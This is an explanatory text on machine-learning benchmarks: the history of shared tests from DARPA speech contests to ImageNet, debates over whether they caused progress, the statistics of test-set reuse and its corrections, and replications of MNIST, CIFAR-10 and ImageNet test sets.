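A series of record scores can't show what caused an improvement, because methods, training data and computers all changed together. LeCun and colleagues noted that five years before their comparison, a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several months of training and more data than anyone had. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), the paper that introduced CapsNet, notes that DropConnect's 0.21% error rate on MNIST relied on a committee of networks and on rotated and rescaled training digits. Without these, its error rate was 0.39%, no better than some simpler networks. The scores also can't show whether the benchmark itself led researchers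 to the better methods.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative because they show what caused even a tiny difference in accuracy. An and colleagues trained 30 copies of a network with and without altered training images. The alterations raised average accuracy from 99.68% to 99.76%. Removing batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, lowered it to 99.63%.

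The scores also don't show whether a gain on one benchmark holds on another. Byerly and colleagues tested this by training their three-branch network and a plainer one ten times each on four datasets, including CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Three-branch network | Plainer network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.77% | 99.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.69% | 93.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.93% | 88.75% |
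| CIFAR-100 | 63.83% | 62.38% |

The three-branch network had the higher average on all four datasets, so its advantage extended beyond MNIST. But its accuracy reached record level only on MNIST, and Byerly and colleagues acknowledged that its scores on the other three were not competitive with the best methods of the time. They had designed the network for digits and kept it small, while the leading CIFAR networks were many times larger.

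## Historical argument: did shared tests cause progress?

Programs for reading digits improved greatly after 1995, but they might have improved just as much if every laboratory had kept testing on its own digits. Many researchers think not, and they credit shared tests with much of the progress in machine learning. Their argument has four steps:

1. If many groups use the same public dataset and the same score, and compete openly, they can compare their results.
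2. Comparable results let good ideas spread quickly and let funders see whether a field is progressing.
3. Fields that worked this way advanced faster than fields that did not.
4. Shared tests therefore drove the advance.

The history of speech recognition supports the claims about comparison and funding fairly well. The claim that fields with shared tests progressed faster rests mostly on examples. Even if it is true, those fields may have differed in other ways, such as how much computing power they could use.

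### From early pattern recognition to the common task method

In the late 1950s, Bill Highleyman collected data for pattern recognition and shared it with other researchers. Donoho notes in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that some of them were in effect already competing on it. Others made their own test material, including Frank Rosenblatt, who tested the perceptron, an early neural network, on altered versions of two characters, E and X.

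Shared tests became common only after a funding crisis. For decades the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave a few AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstruct this period from archives and 45 interviews. They cite a DARPA-commissioned history in which the agency's managers, who often didn't understand the work, assessed it by watching how nervous the speaker was and how the other grantees reacted.

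Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 the DARPA manager Allen Sears therefore proposed a contest. Each team's program would transcribe previously unseen recordings, the team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods.

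His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns the statistics of speech from recordings. The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part. Such models dated from the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Larger computers and more digital recordings had since made them practical, and the contest improved their reputation.

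Wayne also had NIST prepare shared speech data. The first dataset, TIMIT, came out as a prototype in 1988 with 6,300 recorded sentences from 630 speakers, already divided into training and test sets. The textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes Kenneth Church as saying that DARPA could start funding speech research again because the project was "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and could keep funding it because the agency could measure progress. Church adds that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour.

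The practice spread to text retrieval and computer vision, and NIST's 1992 digit competition belongs to the same tradition. In machine learning, graduate student David Aha put a collection of datasets online in 1987 so that people could compare their results with earlier ones without entering a contest. Freiesleben and Zezulka attribute the new norm largely to DARPA's authority and money. In speech recognition, the shared test and renewed funding arrived together, which makes the field a less clear example of a shared test causing progress than it seems.

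The linguist Mark Liberman calls this way of working the common task method. As Donoho describes it, competitors enrol to outperform one another on a public benchmark. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces how the method grew out of collaboration and standardisation, and how the Netflix Prize of 2006 to 2009 later made it more competitive.

### Donoho's three practices

Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, thinks the recent progress came from sharing data and sharing code that anyone can rerun exactly, as well as from competition. In a field with all three practices, a researcher can reproduce another group's result within minutes, change something, and post a new score for others to beat. He calls this "frictionless reproducibility".

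Donoho argues for this partly by considering what happens when one practice is missing. With shared data and code but no challenge, researchers have no agreed task to improve on. With data and a challenge but no code, they can't build directly on one another's programs. With code and a challenge but no shared data, as in much clinical research, they can't check the results. He writes that progress "seems notably slower" in such fields, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

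Donoho's own examples give the claim mixed support. The Netflix Prize offered a million dollars for better predictions of film ratings and drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. Donoho classifies it as a challenge without shared code, but it convinced researchers that matrix factorisation was useful. This method describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a rating. Others had proposed it for films in 1998 and something similar for search in 1990, and a clear leaderboard was apparently enough to revive it.

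The protein-structure contest CASP is harder to reconcile with the idea that the practices determined the speed of progress. By Donoho's account, CASP has followed all three rigorously since 1994, and for most of that time predictions improved gradually. They then jumped when DeepMind entered with machine-learning methods and far more computing power. The practices were already in place, so they can't explain the jump on their own.

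Easy sharing also doesn't guarantee that the best idea spreads. Donoho describes how Seurat, a program for analysing gene activity in single cells, quickly became almost compulsory in its field. He had studied some of its competitors and concluded that Seurat won because it was the easiest to adopt, "almost divorced from other considerations".

A comparison between fields, perhaps with cognitive science, would be more convincing. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large study in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be reproduced. Sharing is worse there than in machine learning. But cognitive scientists also study people, and testing people is slow and expensive, so the difference in sharing may explain little of any difference in how fast the fields progress.

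### Hardt's case for rankings

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because in theory they should have failed. Statisticians advise researchers to keep test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers publish theirs online and score models on them thousands of times.

His explanation is that a benchmark mainly provides a ranking of models. Accuracy often changes a lot between datasets, but the order of the models changes much less. Models that do better on CIFAR-10 mostly do better on ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, and the order on ImageNet carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet, and found that the main ImageNet-era designs ranked in the same order when trained on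 it from scratch.

The ImageNot experiment fills a gap in the causal argument by showing that the designs that win on ImageNet also win elsewhere. If rankings carry over, researchers who compete on dog breeds will also tend to find methods that work on other pictures, even if telling breeds apart has no value in itself. But the designs in the experiment came from people who had spent years competing on ImageNet, so the experiment can't show what they would have invented without it.

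Rankings can also be unstable. The essay *Position* (2026) cites work on a "benchmark lottery", in which the choice of test set decides which method ranks first, and other work in which random variation between training runs is larger than the reported gain. Hardt limits his claim to the ImageNet era. On today's language benchmarks, which combine many tasks, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

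### ImageNet in 2012

People who argue that shared tests caused progress most often cite the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Programs learned from about 1.3 million photographs and sorted new ones into 1,000 classes. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the program's five guesses.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, who had made CIFAR-10, and his colleagues Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used more conventional methods. AlexNet made about 42% fewer errors, a gap too large to be due to chance.

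The field changed direction almost at once. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates from 90,000 papers at 14 leading venues and found that work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) rose sharply in 2013. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also treats 2013 as the first year of the new era.

Several people who lived through the change credit the contest with making neural networks accepted. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around neural networks and says that without such benchmarks, acceptance might have taken many more years. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), Benjamin Recht goes further and calls the contest the reason people use neural networks today instead of other methods. Recht had criticized the field's habits in 2017, when he and Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to "alchemy".

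Koch and Peterson call AlexNet nearly identical in design to the convolutional network that Yann LeCun built in 1989, five years before MNIST. AlexNet was far bigger, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. Its makers could train it because ImageNet supplied enough labelled pictures and because they used graphics chips, which Andrew Ng and his students had shown in 2007 to speed up neural networks greatly.

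The benchmark provided training data and, separately, a public comparison. A laboratory with the same images and chips could have built AlexNet without any contest, but the contest probably led other researchers to believe the result sooner. Others had already used graphics chips to train deeper networks, and the field had not adopted the approach. That is modest evidence for Wilson's view, though none of those networks had won a prominent contest by as large a margin as AlexNet.

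Hidden Markov models and matrix factorisation were also years old when public tests led people to adopt them. The history is therefore stronger evidence that shared tests speed up the adoption of ideas than that they produce them.

Shared tests can also slow the adoption of better methods, and handwritten digits are the best example. According to *Datasets*, interest in neural networks faded in the 1990s partly because support vector machines were competitive with them on NIST's digits, as in the 1995 comparison on MNIST. The advantage of large networks appeared only with much more data and computing power, so a small, easy test could not reveal it. Neural networks also lost favor because they were slow and difficult to train. But if the digit tests did influence the field, they may have led researchers away from the methods that later succeeded.

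### More computing power, and the benchmarks nobody remembers

Computing power also grew rapidly during the years of fast progress. Donoho estimates that the world's computing capacity is perhaps 10,000 times what it was when the smartphone era began, and that better ways of organising computation added another factor of 1,000. He argues that this growth alone doesn't explain why machine learning moved faster than other fields, because anyone who pays can use the extra capacity. That is fair, but some methods use extra computing power much better than others, and neural networks happened to suit graphics chips well.

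Software improved too, though cause and effect are hard to separate. Hardt describes a large collection of shared tools that grew up around ImageNet and made each new experiment easier. The benchmark therefore probably led to some of the better software, which should count in its favour.

The list of famous benchmarks is also a biased sample. By Donoho's count, researchers and companies have run thousands of challenges with millions of entries. The collection that Aha started now holds more than 500 datasets. Histories of the field discuss perhaps a dozen of these. If most of the rest led to nothing, shared tests may be common in successful fields without contributing much to their success. A fair estimate of their effect would have to include the failures. Hardt concedes that the success of benchmarks is more "a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

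### The replies to Donoho

Sixteen replies appeared alongside Donoho's article. In one of them, *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, Gelman (2024) agrees that sharing code and data helps. But he notes that people usually credit new algorithms, big data and fast parallel computing for progress, and he thinks part of the effect of sharing was to spread ideas "that would have been developed anyway". He adds that reproducible work can still be bad, and that computer scientists complain to him that many prominent conference papers can't be reproduced.

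Andrew Gelman also objects to Donoho's remark that only research with all three practices is "truly empirical science". All three are recent, so almost no earlier science would qualify. The objection is good, but the causal claim doesn't depend on the remark.

Gelman also complains that competitions are narrow, but Donoho's article describes challenges that don't reward predictive accuracy. One compares the speed of optimisation programs, and another tested methods for finding groups of patients in simulated clinical trials. In machine learning, however, accuracy has remained the usual goal.

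Jessica Hullman, whose comments Gelman reprinted in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, agrees that machine learning gained from testing on held-out data. But she finds it hard to tell how much of the apparent success comes from fitting models to the standard benchmarks. She had just seen a chart showing that guaranteed resistance to deliberately misleading inputs had barely improved in seven or eight years on datasets including MNIST and ImageNet.

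In his reply, "The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility", Recht says he agrees and adds an analysis of the mechanism and its drawbacks. He compares the practice to distributed optimisation, in which many computers each work on part of a problem and share their results. On this view, thousands of small attempts and a common score lead the field to better methods, so no single researcher needs a good overall plan.

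Peter Rousseeuw titled his reply to Donoho's article "An Alternate History for Machine Learning?", and the article does propose one. Donoho argues that neural networks were not essential. He cites later work showing that a design which is easier to explain and needs much less computation could have matched AlexNet's improvement. He suggests that if somebody had entered it in 2012, the money and talent might have gone to it instead.

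Koch and Peterson disagree, because they found that other methods could not exploit graphics chips or large datasets as fully. The disagreement is about whether a rival would have kept improving for another ten years, and the work Donoho cites doesn't settle that because it concerns the 2012 result.

*Data Science* (2025) raises a different worry about the world Donoho describes. If computational discoveries come ever faster, researchers may stop connecting them to theory, and the field could split in two. As a remedy, the paper proposes measuring which discoveries are useful and which are redundant.

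### Did benchmarking narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarking made AI research productive, but they argue that it also helped turn the field into a "monoculture" devoted to one approach and one measure of success. Papers on the older methods continued to appear at a roughly constant rate after 2013, but their share shrank because the field was growing so fast.

They explain this partly by incentives. If a paper needs a record score to appear in a leading venue, the safest plan is to change the current best model slightly. Reporting has also narrowed. Early papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed which methods needed little data. Most papers now give only tables of accuracy. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that, as a result, the tests suit deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with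 size, better than they suit its rivals.

Timing is a problem for this argument. By Koch and Peterson's own account, benchmarks dominated for about 25 years before 2012, yet decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all flourished in those years. Benchmarking alone therefore did not narrow the field. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this and give equal weight to graphics chips, huge datasets and large technology companies' money.

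Their opponents have several answers. LeCun responded angrily to the "alchemy" speech, saying that avoiding effective methods because nobody can yet explain them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Wilson's account of the stigma suggests that the benchmark made the field more open, at least for a time, because it forced researchers to take an unfashionable method seriously. The same happened with hidden Markov models in 1987. Hardt accepts nearly all of the criticisms, including that benchmarks favour large companies, but replies that a research method that worked this well needs an explanation.

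Both sides may be right about different periods. A new, difficult benchmark can overturn a consensus, as in 1987 and 2012. Once one method leads by a wide margin, the same scoring rule mostly rewards people who refine that method.

### What would separate the causes

Researchers have done little to test directly whether shared benchmarks caused progress. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, complains that many people around machine learning would rather develop new statistical tests than find out why the field's research practices succeed.

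The ideal experiment would give some fields a shared test and withhold it from similar fields with equal money, data and computers. Nobody can run that experiment, but comparing fields that adopted shared tests at different times is a rough substitute. Speech recognition adopted them in 1987, digit recognition in 1992 and protein-structure prediction in 1994, while cheap graphics computing reached all three at about the same time. If shared tests drive progress, each field should have sped up after adopting them, but all three should have sped up together, much later, if computing power matters more.

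Scores from before the first shared test are not comparable, so to find out whether shared tests caused progress, researchers would have to rebuild the old programs and run them all on one later test set. They would also have to consider that funders may have set up tests in fields that were about to improve anyway.

Researchers could separate the effects of ideas and hardware by running old methods with modern computing power and new methods with only as much computing power as the old ones had. This would show how much ideas and hardware each contributed to the scores, but not whether a benchmark had led anyone to the ideas.

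The value of shared code is easier to test. A company that hosts hundreds of competitions could randomly choose which ones require entrants to publish their code as they go, then compare how fast the best scores improve in the two groups. It should list the competitions before they start, so that the comparison includes those that fail.

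## Statistical theory of a test set used many times

The usual 95% confidence interval holds only if nobody used the test data to choose the model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that machine-learning researchers break this condition when they tune a model's settings by its test score, use the score to select variables or decide when to stop training, or let one result suggest the next experiment. Each score contains a little information about that particular set of test images, so a model chosen using earlier scores tends to do better on those images than on new ones of the same kind.

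### How guessing can raise a score

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate the problem with an attack that requires no knowledge of the images. Suppose that a competition hides the labels of a two-class test but reports the accuracy of every answer sheet. An entrant can then do the following:

1. Fill in many answer sheets at random and submit them.
2. Discard every sheet with an accuracy below 50%.
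3. For each image, submit the most common answer among the remaining sheets.

By luck, most of the remaining sheets are right slightly more often than wrong. With 4,000 labels, their average accuracy is about 50.6%. Their errors fall on different images, so the vote cancels many of the errors while the small advantages add up. With k sheets and n labels, the gain over 50% grows roughly as √(k/n). A normal approximation gives these expected accuracies for the final sheet:

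| Hidden labels | 100 random sheets | 1,000 random sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 156 (as many as in BreastMNIST's test set) | 67% | 92% |
| 4,000 | 54% | 61% |
| 10,000 (as many as in MNIST's test set) | 52% | 57% |

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a competition with 12,000 labels, of which only 4,000 counted towards the public score. The public score was strongly inflated, but the same answers stayed at about 50% accuracy on the other 8,000 labels. Rounding the scores gives little protection. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, rounded to five decimal places, and the attack works at that precision on tests of up to 10 billion labels.

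Researchers can inflate a score in much the same way without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example consisted of 10,000 random numbers unrelated to its label. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its test accuracy was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst checked each variable on the test set before using it, which looks like good practice.

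The MNIST records of 2020 and 2021 involved a milder form of test-set reuse, because the researchers selected committees of networks by their scores on the test digits.

### Correcting for repeated use

The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted risk of error among all the uses. A single 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If a researcher plans K measurements and wants at most a 5% chance that any of the K intervals misses, each interval may have a risk of only 5%/K. Instead of two standard errors on either side of the score, the interval then extends z standard errors, where z is the number that a normal variable exceeds, in either direction, with probability 0.05/K. For an error rate of 2% on 10,000 images, one standard error is 0.14 points. The interval is ±0.3 points for one use, ±0.5 for 50 uses, ±0.6 for 1,000 and ±0.8 for a million.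 The width grows roughly as the square root of log K. (Yadav and Bottou write that it grows like log K, but their own formula gives the square root.)

This slow growth depends on the researcher fixing all the models in advance. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues count the possible models when each choice can depend on earlier scores. On 10,000 images a score has 10,001 possible values, and each could lead the researcher to a different second model. The third model has about 100 million possibilities, and with n images the kth has (n + 1)^(k − 1). A Bonferroni correction has to cover every model that the researcher might have tested. The possible error over k models therefore grows as √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of √((log k)/n). The guessing attack shows that errors of this size can occur.

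### Why rankings last longer than scores

Often a researcher only wants to know which of two models is better, and this requires much less certainty about the error rates themselves. On a shared test set, the models' scores differ only because of images that one gets wrong and the other gets right. Let n12 be the number of images that only the first model misclassifies, and n21 the number that only the second misclassifies. Yadav and Bottou count the first model as worse if

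n12 − n21 ≥ z·√(n12 + n21)

For 95% confidence, z is about 1.64 because the test is one-sided. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, have no effect.

If one model misclassifies 200 of 10,000 images and a second misclassifies 170, their separate intervals, each about ±0.3 points, overlap even on the test set's first use. But if the models share 160 of these errors, only the first model misclassifies 40 images (n12) and only the second misclassifies 10 (n21). The difference of 30 is 4.2 times its standard error of √50, or about 7.1. With a Bonferroni correction, the conclusion that the first model is worse holds at 95% confidence even if this is one of 4,545 comparisons. The estimate of each model's error rate becomes uncertain much sooner. After 50 uses, the interval for the first model is 2% ± 0.5 points, which includes the second model's 1.7%.

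Yadav and Bottou add that four extra errors in 10,000 are enough to show that a model is worse. By their formula, this is true only if there are almost no disagreements the other way. With n12 = 4 and n21 = 0, the difference of four exceeds the required 3.3. With n12 = 14 and n21 = 10, the difference is still four but would have to be at least eight. Even the first case is borderline, because if the two models were equally good, there would be a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) that all four disagreements went against the first model. A strict test would therefore require five.

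Pairing helps less when accuracy is close to 100%, because the classifiers disagree on few images. The best MNIST committee of 2018 got 18 digits wrong, and the 2021 committee got 13 wrong. At best, the newer one corrected five errors and made no new ones. Even then, by the formula, the conclusion that it is better would hold for at most three comparisons, and researchers have published hundreds of results on those digits. Readers also can't calculate n12 and n21 from published error rates alone.

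The similarity of models also makes their absolute scores more reliable. Mania and colleagues compared 66 models on ImageNet and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If the models had made their errors independently, the figure would have been 62%. A test set that happens to be easy for one model is probably easy for the others too, so testing them all adds less risk than testing unrelated models. With the ordinary correction for testing many models, researchers can test 257,397 models chosen in advance on ImageNet's 50,000 images and have a 95% chance that every score is within one point of the truth. Taking similarity into account raises that number of models about fourfold.

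### Revealing less about the test set

A host who keeps the labels secret can limit what entrants learn from each score. Dwork and colleagues designed a "reusable holdout" for this purpose, which works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a model, and a program compares its accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one point, the program returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
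3. If they differ by more, the program returns the test accuracy with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also varies the threshold slightly at random.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The method comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Here it limits how much the answers depend on any one test example. In the experiment with random variables, it prevented the false 63%, though its answers could be off by four points, the threshold used. When 20 of the variables did contain weak information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

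In theory, the host can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of the models overfit the training data. But to answer even 100 questions to within ten points at 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.4 million test examples with the smallest possible budget. The experiment succeeded with 10,000 examples and looser settings, so the guarantee is probably far too cautious, but the theorem doesn't cover a host who uses those settings.

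Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. The host compares each submission with the entrant's best score so far. If the new score is better by a fixed margin, the host publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the host repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, a score can improve only about 100 times, however many models someone submits. The entrant therefore can't learn much about the test labels. For k submissions and n test examples, the error of the best published score is at most about ((log k)/n)^(1/3), whereas with ordinary scoring it can grow as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √((log k)/n).

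The drawback is that entrants learn little about submissions that don't clearly improve on their best. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains the benefit of limiting feedback in this way. Under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no efficient method can keep giving valid scores for more than about n² adaptively chosen models on a test set of n images, or 100 million models for 10,000 images. A host who only has to identify the best model, or rank some of them, avoids this limit.

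A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically at one standard error of the paired difference. In the example with 40 and 10 disagreements, the margin is about seven images, so the improvement of 30 would easily pass. This version withstood the guessing attack, even after Blum and Hardt adapted it to the new version. They also ran the Ladder on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, where it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows only that the Ladder did no harm there.

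Neither method can protect MNIST, SVHN or MedMNIST, because their makers published the test labels, so anyone can score a model privately as often as they like. But Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. This may be one reason public test sets have stayed useful for longer than the worst-case analysis suggests.

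### Many classes slow overfitting

The number of classes may be another reason. In a two-class test, an entrant who learns that an answer is wrong also learns the right one, whereas with ten classes nine possibilities remain. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with m equally likely classes, k submissions and n test examples, the gain from reuse is at most about √(k/(nm)), up to a logarithmic factor and provided k is not too large. An attacker therefore needs roughly m times as many submissions for the same gain.

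The proof assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the labels at the start. Real researchers start with a good model, so Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the difficult images as n and only the plausible labels for them as m. They tested this on ImageNet with a model that was 75.1% accurate. After 5,200 submissions, an attack that used all the model's predictions gained 0.42 points. The gain rose to 1.44 points when the attack targeted only the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident, and to 3.0 points when it also chose only between the model's two most likely classes for each of those images.

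MNIST has ten classes, but a digit that a good program misclassifies often has only two plausible readings, such as 4 and 9. The ten classes therefore probably protect less against overfitting to the test set than the theorem suggests. BreastMNIST is much more vulnerable because it has only two classes and a tiny test set.

The theory describes the worst case, and measured results have been milder. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), for example, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over 100 Kaggle competitions.

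### Benchmarks that keep adding difficult examples

Some researchers have proposed changing the dataset continually instead of protecting it. In a dynamic benchmark, people look for examples that the current model gets wrong and add them to the data, and researchers then train a new model. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analysed an idealised version in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In each round, researchers find a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data. Annotators then find all the cases in the wider population that this model gets wrong, and the organiser mixes them with the earlier data. The final classifier combines the predictions of the models from all rounds by vote.

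The first three rounds can reduce the error from order ε to order ε². Suppose that ε is 1% and that the starting data match the population. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of the population. Those cases make up half of the next dataset, so the second model can get at most 2% of them wrong without exceeding 1% error on that dataset. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 0.02% of the population. The third round limits the remaining overlaps in a similar way, and a vote of the three models fails only where at least two of them are wrong.

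Further rounds may bring no improvement. As the sets of errors accumulate, each makes up a smaller share of the data, so a new model can get old cases wrong again and still stay within its permitted error. Shirali and colleagues proved that after three or more rounds, the final error can still be ε²/8 or more, however the data and the votes are weighted.

The theorem shows that progress can stall, but not how often it does. Shirali and colleagues therefore simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They kept only examples that an initial model had classified correctly, so an error of zero was possible. On both datasets, the error of the vote still levelled off above zero. This is moderate evidence that stalling is common, but the team used small models and gave more weight to existing examples instead of collecting new ones.

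Wrong labels make the problem worse. No model can reliably predict a random label, so the annotators keep finding these examples and adding them. If such examples make up more than ε of the population, they soon become a substantial part of the dataset. In a fixed benchmark, noisy labels seem to harm the ranking of models less. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a related proof that, with unreliable annotators, collecting only one label per example is best for ranking.

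A more elaborate design can reduce the error to order ε³. The organiser runs the three-round process three times, starting each run with the errors of the earlier ones, and takes a majority vote of the three results. That takes nine rounds of model building, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no dynamic benchmark that had run for more than 20. They also assumed that annotators find all of a model's errors, which real annotators can't do, so the gains are less certain in practice than the stalling.

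### Distribution shift and other gaps in the theory

Most of these results assume that the test examples are independent draws from one fixed population, so every interval above is too narrow if many images share a writer or a patient. The corrections also require K, the number of models tried, which nobody knows for MNIST because researchers publish only some of the models they try.

The theory of reuse also assumes that information about the test labels reaches a model only through scores. Hardt notes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that developers now train models on huge collections of web pages, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's training data resembles the test. A worse model may score higher because it was trained on more such data. Hardt proposes training all the models further on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

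The theory's most serious omission is distribution shift. Even after a million planned uses, the corrected interval for a 2% error rate on 10,000 images is only ±0.8 points. In NIST's 1992 comparison, a classifier's error rate rose by about five points when the test digits came from students instead of census workers. No correction for reuse covers that change, because it comes from neither repeated testing nor chance in drawing the sample. Even a million census workers' digits, used once, would not have revealed it. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a shift in the data is "far more dangerous" than overuse of a suitable test set.

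## Replications on new test images

The theory of test-set reuse describes how misleading a score could be. Researchers measure the effect in practice by building a new test set using the original procedure, running the old models on it unchanged, and comparing the models' scores and rankings on the two sets.

If the models make more errors on the new images, reuse is only one possible reason. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the increase into three parts. Let S be a model's error rate on the old test set and D its error rate over the whole population those images came from. S′ and D′ are the same quantities for the new set. Then

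S′ − S = (D − S) + (D′ − D) + (S′ − D′)

D − S is the effect of reuse, plus any luck in the old sample. D′ − D comes from differences between the two populations, and S′ − D′ is luck in the new sample, which is small if the new test set is large. The effect of reuse can't be separated from a change of population with only one model, but it becomes easier with many, because later models had more opportunity to benefit from reuse. If they did, their lead over earlier models should shrink on the new images.

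### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST's makers prepared 60,000 test digits but published only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou recovered the other 50,000, which let them test well-known methods on digits that nobody had used for tuning. The table shows the error rates of models trained on the usual MNIST training set. The four TFKR models are programs that people posted online in response to an MNIST challenge.

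| Method | 10,000 published digits | 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (three) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| TFKR-b, convolutional network | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| TFKR-d, convolutional network | 0.58% | 0.69% |
| TFKR-c, convolutional network | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
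| VGG-11, convolutional network | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| TFKR-a, committee of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every method did slightly worse on the recovered digits. Error rates on reconstructed copies of the published digits were within 0.01 points of those on the originals, so flaws in the reconstruction don't explain the difference.

The order of the methods hardly changed. Only two adjacent pairs swapped places, VGG-11 with ResNet-18 and LeNet-5 with TFKR-b. In both pairs, the leader had made only four fewer errors on the 10,000 published digits. The best number of neighbours for the nearest-neighbour classifier and the best settings for the support vector machine were also the same on both sets. For the network with one hidden layer, the best size was 700 units on the published digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but networks from 300 to 1,100 units had been statistically indistinguishable.

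This is the cleanest of the replications because the new digits come from the same pool as the old ones. Both sets were prepared together for MNIST. The same 250 students wrote about half the digits in each, and census workers wrote the rest, so D′ − D should be close to zero.

Even here, reuse may not explain the whole increase. A nearest-neighbour method has almost nothing to tune, yet its error rate rose by nearly as much as LeNet-5's. Only 48 census workers wrote the census half of the published test set, and other workers wrote most of the recovered census digits. If the 48 wrote more clearly than their colleagues, every method would do better on the published digits even without overfitting.

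### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

No such reserve existed for CIFAR-10, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had to repeat its makers' work:

1. They found each CIFAR-10 image's exact copy in Tiny Images, which gave them its search term, and listed the 25 most common terms for each class. The most common one for airplanes was "stealth bomber", so a random set of airplanes would not have been a fair match.
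2. One author took the role of the student labellers. For each term, this author looked at the existing CIFAR-10 images and then chose new ones from Tiny Images, following the original instructions.
3. A second author took the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work, and removed unclear images.
4. They drew about 2,000 images with the same mix of terms as CIFAR-10 and removed near-copies of images already in it.
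5. Only then did they run any models.

For ImageNet, the team collected photographs from Flickr that were uploaded in about the same period as the originals. It mixed the new and original images into the same tasks on Mechanical Turk, where workers saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that showed a given class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 classes, the team chose ten new images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

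| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, whereas chance in drawing the new images accounts for only about one point either way. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and their new scores lay close to a straight line:

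- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

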